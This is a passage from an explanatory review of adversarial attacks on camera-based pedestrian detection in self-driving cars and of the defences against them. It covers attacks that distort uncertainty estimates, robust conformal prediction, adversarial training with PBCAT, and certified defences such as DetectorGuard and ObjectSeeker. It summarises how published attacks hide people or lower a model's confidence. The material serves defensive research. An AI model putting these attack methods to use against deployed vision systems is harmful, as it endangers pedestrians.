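P(A is empty) = exp(−∫ λ over A).

If the expected number in the car's path is 0.05, the probability that the path is empty is e^(−0.05) = 0.951, so the probability that something is there is 0.049. This is well above the break-even point for braking in the earlier example. The network can produce this estimate without drawing any boxes.

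A more obvious approach is to label each pixel as road or not road and multiply the probabilities, but this treats neighbouring pixels as independent. If each of 1,000 pixels is 99.9% likely to be road, the product is only 37%, so the car would brake almost all the time, even on a clear road.

Riedlinger and colleagues tested the probabilities on random boxes of 1,000 pixels in German street scenes. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability that a box was empty and how often such boxes were actually empty. For object centres, the error was 0.0029 with their method and 0.2245 with pixel labels from the same type of network. In a harder test, where an empty box couldn't overlap any object, their method's error was 0.0842. Probabilities calculated from the scores of two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, had an error of 0.9915, close to the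 worst possible.

A low calibration error doesn't prove that the network can locate people. In a picture of about 2.1 million pixels with 20 objects, a random box of 1,000 pixels has about a 1% chance of containing an object's centre, so a model that always gave a 99% probability of empty would also have an error near zero. A better test for driving would use the car's actual path and count how often the network rated it empty when someone was in it.

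The method also lowered detection accuracy. Its three versions scored between 49 and 56 on a strict form of average precision (AP), averaged over people and vehicles, while Faster R-CNN scored 59.

None of these tests involved an attack. The density map comes from a neural network, so an attacker who knows the network could follow its gradient to lower the density around a person, just as they could lower a confidence score. Riedlinger and colleagues say their probabilities cover aleatoric uncertainty and suggest combining them with a method that estimates epistemic uncertainty. Estimating epistemic uncertainty would matter more against unfamiliar patterns.

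### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

Attackers can target uncertainty estimates directly. In 2017, one defence used dropout to flag adversarial images and caught 96% of them on CIFAR-10, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Ledda and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner soon bypassed it 98% of the time, though the attack needed unusually large perturbations.

An attack can distort a model's confidence without changing its predictions, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal it. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made image classifiers less confident when they were right and more confident when they were wrong. The attack takes one step along the gradient of the confidence score. If this changes the predicted label, the attack keeps halving the step until the label stays the same.

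On EfficientNet, a classifier with 78% accuracy, the attack changed each input by an average of about two-thirds of a brightness step on a 255-step scale. Afterwards, almost all of the most confident 20% of the classifier's answers were wrong. The attack also worked without access to the target's parameters. Galil and El-Yaniv measured a model's error rate on its most confident answers, averaged over different cutoffs for how many answers a user accepts. The attack raised this rate from 7% to 46% for a single network and from 6% to 38% for an ensemble of five.

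Their attacker has to know the right answer for each picture to decide whether to raise or lower the model's confidence. This requirement seriously limits a large-scale attack on a classifier, but someone hiding a person already meets it, because they know the person is there.

Ledda and colleagues tested attacks that aim only to reduce uncertainty, whether or not the answer is correct. With dropout, the attack finds the label with the highest average score across runs and pushes every run towards it, so the runs no longer disagree. Strong attacks of this kind could make networks more certain about unfamiliar types of picture than about familiar ones, the opposite of what an uncertainty estimate should show.

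The most relevant test for hidden people used a network that labels every pixel in an image. The attack pushed all the pixels towards the most common label, usually "background". In the examples shown, this reduced both kinds of uncertainty across the whole image, including at the edges of objects, where uncertainty is normally high. Pushing pixels towards other wrong labels reduced it less. Someone hiding a person also wants the network to label that person "background", so a hiding attack and an attack on uncertainty may need much the same perturbation. Covering the whole scene, including places without boxes, therefore does not by itself make an uncertainty estimate safe.

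Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than single networks, and larger ensembles more resilient still, whereas Ledda and colleagues found an ensemble of five the least robust method they tested. At the strongest setting, their attacks cut its variance to about a millionth, compared with about a ten-thousandth for dropout. Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with other uncertainty methods and used attacks of 150 steps, while Galil and El-Yaniv compared them with single networks and used a simpler attack. Both results can be true, because an ensemble may be harder to mislead than one network and still fail when an attacker optimises against all its members at once.

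All these attacks were digital and altered whole images. They show that low uncertainty does not prove safety, but they do not show that a printed pattern could keep a car's uncertainty estimate low throughout its approach.

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) found only one earlier work that proposed defences against attacks on uncertainty estimates. The earlier work proposed two, training the model on attacked pictures and moving low confidence scores into a higher range.

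### Conformal prediction with an allowance for attacks

Conformal prediction can regain its guarantee if the threshold allows for the worst attack of a given size. Gendler and colleagues proposed the first method of this kind in 2021. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains that the method averages the model's score over many copies of the picture with random noise added. On a suitable scale, a perturbation of length at most ε changes the averaged score by at most ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Lowering the detection threshold by that amount keeps everyone who would have been detected without the attack.

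Allowing for larger perturbations quickly lowers the threshold. If the scale counts standard deviations of a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.90 falls to 0.61 when ε equals σ, to 0.24 at 2σ and to 0.003 at 4σ, where nearly everything counts as a possible person. In the invented classifier used earlier, the patch that changed 400 inputs by 0.5 each has a length of √(400 × 0.5²) = 10. Even with noise of 0.5, enough to ruin most pictures, ε/σ would be 20 and the threshold practically zero. These methods therefore suit faint perturbations much better than printed patches.

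The original method also did not account for the error from averaging over a limited number of noisy copies. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), a later correction often produced sets containing every possible label. In a car, this would be like a detection system that always reports that someone might be there. The paper instead uses software that calculates limits on a network's output without adding noise.

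Much of the work since then has tried to reduce the computation required. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski needed about 150 noisy copies per picture for useful results, where earlier methods used around 10,000. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. Its method can also leave the ordinary sets unchanged and calculate how much an attack of any given size could reduce their reliability. An engineer could then see how much protection remains under attack, without adding any false alarms.

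A simpler option is to calibrate on attacked pictures. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that stronger attacks during calibration changed the coverage in a predictable direction. With a suitable calibration attack strength, coverage stayed close to the target over a range of attack strengths. But an attacker may find a pattern that lowers scores more than the calibration attacks did, as happened with many defences that clean pictures.

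Heavy computation remained a problem in November 2026. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the robust version of risk control, the type of method Andéol and colleagues used for detection, requires the worst possible loss for every calibration example, which is itself hard to find.

With all these methods, an attack still moves the score, and the aim is to limit how far. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), which concerns attacks on computer networks, proposes calculating the score only from properties that the attacker's changes don't affect, so that the guarantee holds exactly. Such properties are hard to find in a camera image of a pedestrian, because a printed pattern can change every visible detail of her clothes. The pattern doesn't affect her distance as measured by lidar, so disagreement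 between the two sensors could raise the car's uncertainty even when the camera's own uncertainty estimate stays low.

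## Adversarial training and provable guarantees

Adversarial training changes the detector itself by training it on attacked pictures, whereas cleaning a picture or measuring uncertainty leaves the detector as easy to fool as before. The evidence that this works comes only from tests, so a new attack may still succeed. Certified defences come with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, but so far the proof holds for only a minority of objects when the patch is on the object.

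### Training against the worst attack

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make its average error on the training pictures small. Adversarial training tries to keep the error small even after an attacker has done her worst to each picture:

minimise over θ: average over pictures of [maximum over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)].

Here x is a picture, y its correct boxes and labels, δ the attacker's change and L the detector's error. The inner maximization is an attack, usually projected gradient descent. The outer minimization is normal training on the attacked picture. Training changes the detector's weights, so old attacks become outdated and the software has to keep computing new ones.

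Adversarial training against patches takes a lot of computation because the software has to find a good position for each patch as well as its contents, and a detector's training pictures often contain several objects. One older method, designed for classifiers, tries t positions at each of k attack steps. For a picture with n objects, it would need n × k × (1 + t) passes through the network. With 7 objects, 10 steps and 10 positions, that is 770 passes.

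Li, Zhu and colleagues reduced this to a single pass in *PBCAT* (2025). Their method places a square at a random position within an object's box, because a fixed position would let the detector learn to locate people by their patches. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones and uses the gradient to keep the 32 where a change would raise the error most. For a person 50 pixels wide and 150 high, the 32 squares would cover about 13% of the box. About half of the objects get a patch, so the detector also learns from people without one.

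The method then adds a faint perturbation of at most 4 brightness steps out of 255 to the whole picture. To save time, it calculates the gradients for the weights and the attack together and reuses each batch of pictures eight times while the attack improves. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for adversarial training with faint perturbations alone.

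Training on patches combined with faint perturbations worked much better than training on patches alone. A detector trained only on patches had an AP of 35.4 against the 2019 patch, no better than the 37.3 of an ordinary detector. Adding the perturbations raised this to 72.8, and choosing the small squares by gradient raised it to 77.6. In one comparison, doubling the sides of the square cut AP against the repeating clothing texture from 50.8 to 24.6. Li and colleagues guess that large, strong patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

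### How well PBCAT works

The table shows AP for people with Faster R-CNN. The attacker had full access to each trained detector.

| Training | Photographs, no attack | 2019 patch | Rendered people, no attack | Repeating texture | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint perturbations only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

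The results for clothing are the most striking because PBCAT's training did not include clothing. Li and colleagues also tested ten defences that do not use adversarial training, and none exceeded an AP of 6.0 against either garment.

The method lowered AP by 0.8 points on unattacked photographs and raised it by 6.1 points on unattacked rendered people. Training with faint perturbations alone gave the same rise, so the gain probably comes from something the two methods share. Both start from a network that has already had adversarial training on ImageNet. No such network was available for the YOLO detectors, so Li and colleagues left them out, although much of the research on hiding attacks uses YOLO.

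PBCAT protected the other two detectors unevenly. With FCOS, a one-stage detector, it raised AP against the repeating texture from 0.0 to 55.1, but against the 2019 patch only from 53.9 to 58.0. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, it raised AP against the patch from 2.4 to 56.3, but AP against the texture reached only 16.8.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. When the method kept 70% of the small squares instead of half, AP against the texture on Faster R-CNN fell from 60.2 to 19.0. Li and colleagues compared settings using the same attacks that appear in their main results, so those results may overstate the method's performance. Their physical test used only four videos of people in adversarial clothing. They report that the method detected the wearers in most frames, but do not give a detection rate.

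A newer defence for driving, *AdROD* (2026), uses one network to generate many versions of a detector, so an attacker has to find a patch that works on all of them. Patches optimised against more versions were weaker. This may show that the defence is strong, but a better-optimised attack might still succeed, as it might against the cleaning methods that are hard to attack.

### A second network that raises an alert

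A certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how well anyone optimised an attack. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gave the first such guarantee against patches that hide objects from detectors.

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network whose outputs each depend on a square of only 33 × 33 pixels. The squares for neighbouring outputs are offset by 8 pixels. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels can therefore affect at most (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 outputs in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 outputs for a picture of 416 × 416 pixels. DetectorGuard also replaces negative outputs with zero, so a patch can erase the evidence for a person in the outputs it reaches, but it can't create negative evidence that cancels the rest.

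The software adds up this evidence and marks the places where it is strong. If the ordinary detector has drawn no box over a cluster of marks, the system raises an alert. If the detector draws a box where the second network finds nothing, the system keeps the box, because the second network often misses objects.

To certify an object, a tester uses an unattacked picture in which the detector finds the object. For every allowed patch position, the tester sets the affected outputs to zero and checks whether a cluster remains inside the object's box. If one always remains, no patch of that size can stop the system from either detecting part of the object or raising an alert.

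Few objects passed this test. With YOLOv4 on the KITTI driving pictures, the guarantee covered 30.6% of objects when the patch was far from them and 2.1% when it was on them. One reason is that 44.6% of the objects were smaller than the patch, which could cover them up.

Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could hand control back to the driver after an alert. But the system raised false alerts on 1.7% of unattacked KITTI pictures. At 30 frames per second, that would be about one every two seconds, far too often to hand over control each time.

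### Hiding one side of the picture at a time

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses an ordinary detector, with no second network or alerts. It divides the picture with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides. This gives 120 partial views as well as the original picture. Any line that doesn't cross the patch produces one view without it, so the software doesn't need to know the patch's size, shape or position.

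In a small example, a picture is 120 pixels wide and 100 high. A person's box covers columns 40 to 80 and rows 20 to 80, and she has a patch in columns 44 to 56. The software uses only three vertical lines, at columns 30, 60 and 90.

| Hidden part | Is the patch hidden? | Visible part of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Left of 30 | No | All of her |
| Right of 30 | Yes | None |
| Left of 60 | Yes | Right half |
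| Right of 60 | No | Left half |
| Left of 90 | Yes | None |
| Right of 90 | No | All of her |

Only the view that hides everything left of column 60 removes the patch and still shows part of the person, so nothing the attacker prints can change what the detector finds there. Suppose the detector recognises the right half of the person and draws a box of 20 × 60 = 1,200 pixels.

The software then has to combine the views without producing many boxes for one person. It keeps every box from the original picture and discards a box from a partial view if more than 60% of that box lies inside an original box with the same label. It groups the remaining partial-view boxes and replaces each group with one box that covers them all.

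An attacker could try to exploit this rule by making the detector draw a false "person" box in the original picture, so that the software discards the good one. But the false box would have to cover more than 60% of the good box, and so would itself overlap the person. If b is the good box and g the person's true box, the share of g that the false box covers is more than

(0.6 × area of b − area of b outside g) / area of g.

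In the example this is (0.6 × 1,200 − 0)/2,400 = 30%. The person stays detected whichever box the software keeps.

A certificate requires this to work for every allowed position of the patch. If the patch moved to columns 54 to 66, it would cross the line at column 60 and no vertical line would help. A horizontal line at row 50 could still help if the patch were entirely above it, because the software could hide her upper body and the detector might recognise her legs. A patch that crossed both lines would defeat this small set of masks, so she would have no certificate. Adding more lines reduces the number of such positions.

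### What the proof covers

For a certified object, ObjectSeeker is guaranteed to output a correctly labelled box that covers more than a chosen share of the object. The guarantee holds for one patch of a stated size, at any of the stated positions and with any contents. In the main tests, the patch was a square covering 1% of the picture and the required share was zero, so any overlap counted. Even a box around the whole picture would satisfy this, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge, so a car could detect a person without locating them.

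The table shows the share of objects certified in VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs. Both defences used the same detector, YOLOR. The objects include animals, vehicles and furniture as well as people.

| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 58.9% | 13.7% | 41.5% |
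| Close to the object | 25.1% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 18.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% |

ObjectSeeker certifies more objects than DetectorGuard and, unlike it, also guarantees the label. It reduced AP on unattacked pictures by only 1.4 points on VOC and 1.0 on COCO. The proof works much better for a patch on a nearby wall than for one on a pedestrian's chest. No defence could protect some of the uncertified objects, because 47.2% of COCO objects cover less than 1% of the picture and the patch could hide them completely.

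A second patch makes certification harder because the software has to combine masks in pairs. In a trial with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the picture, the certified share on VOC was 5.1% for patches on the object. The share that is truly guaranteed could be lower but not higher, because Xiang and colleagues checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of patch positions.

The number of views also makes ObjectSeeker slow on a single processor. Xiang and colleagues estimate that it could process a VOC picture in 40 milliseconds, or 25 frames per second, with eight graphics processors and other improvements. DetectorGuard needs about 54 milliseconds with YOLOv4 and two processors.

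### Certified and uncertified defences compared

In their August 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues restricted the attack so they could compare certified defences with methods that clean pictures. They used patches made with T-SEA, the attack designed to transfer between models. The table shows YOLOv3's average precision (AP) in detecting people.

| Defence | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
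|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 27.14 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 68.32 | – |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 | – |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.23 | 83.10 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 82.09 |

NutNet scored 18 points higher than ObjectSeeker with one patch. However, these figures measure performance against one known attack, not the share of people whose detection is certified. AP may also understate how many people ObjectSeeker finds, because a box around only the visible half of a person can count as a miss.

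ObjectSeeker can still be worth choosing despite its lower average, because NutNet's 87.42 is weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attack designed to beat it. Such attacks weakened NutNet elsewhere in the same benchmark, and a better one might weaken it further. No single patch within the stated limits can hide a certified person from ObjectSeeker, even if the patch comes from an attack not yet invented. A manufacturer worried mainly about patterns already in circulation would do better with NutNet, but one worried about a capable attacker has more reason to want a guarantee, even if it covers only a minority of people.

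A car could also run both and accept any person that either one detects. The guarantee would hold as long as no later step deleted ObjectSeeker's boxes.

A tester can issue the certificate only for a labelled picture without a patch. On the road, the car has neither the label nor the unattacked picture, so it can't determine whether the pedestrian in front of it is one of the certified cases. The certified share is measured on test pictures and applies to traffic only if those pictures resemble what the car's camera records.

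### Why clothing falls outside most certificates

Masking works only if the detector can still recognise a person once the whole pattern is covered. With an adversarial T-shirt, a mask could hide everything above the waist and leave the legs. If the trousers carry the pattern too, any mask that covers it leaves little more than the head, which few detectors are likely to recognise as a person. The clothing may also cover more of the picture than the certificate allows. A bounding box 50 pixels wide and 150 high takes up 4.3% of a 416 × 416 picture, so an outfit covering half of that box would be about twice the size of ObjectSeeker's standard test patch.

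Certificates based on noisy copies of the picture, like those for conformal prediction, cover only faint changes. According to Xiang and Mittal, a version for detectors, which takes the median of the outputs, lowered AP on unattacked COCO pictures by more than 10 points. Adversarial clothing is too large for a patch certificate and changes the picture too much for a noise-based one. PBCAT offers some protection against such clothing, but without a proof.

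New certified results for object detectors are hard to find in 2026. *MRCert* (2026) uses masks to certify pictures that may already contain a patch, which is closer to what happens on the road. But it compares one prediction per masked picture, so it suits classifiers better than detectors that must find several people. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed for certification, but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work.
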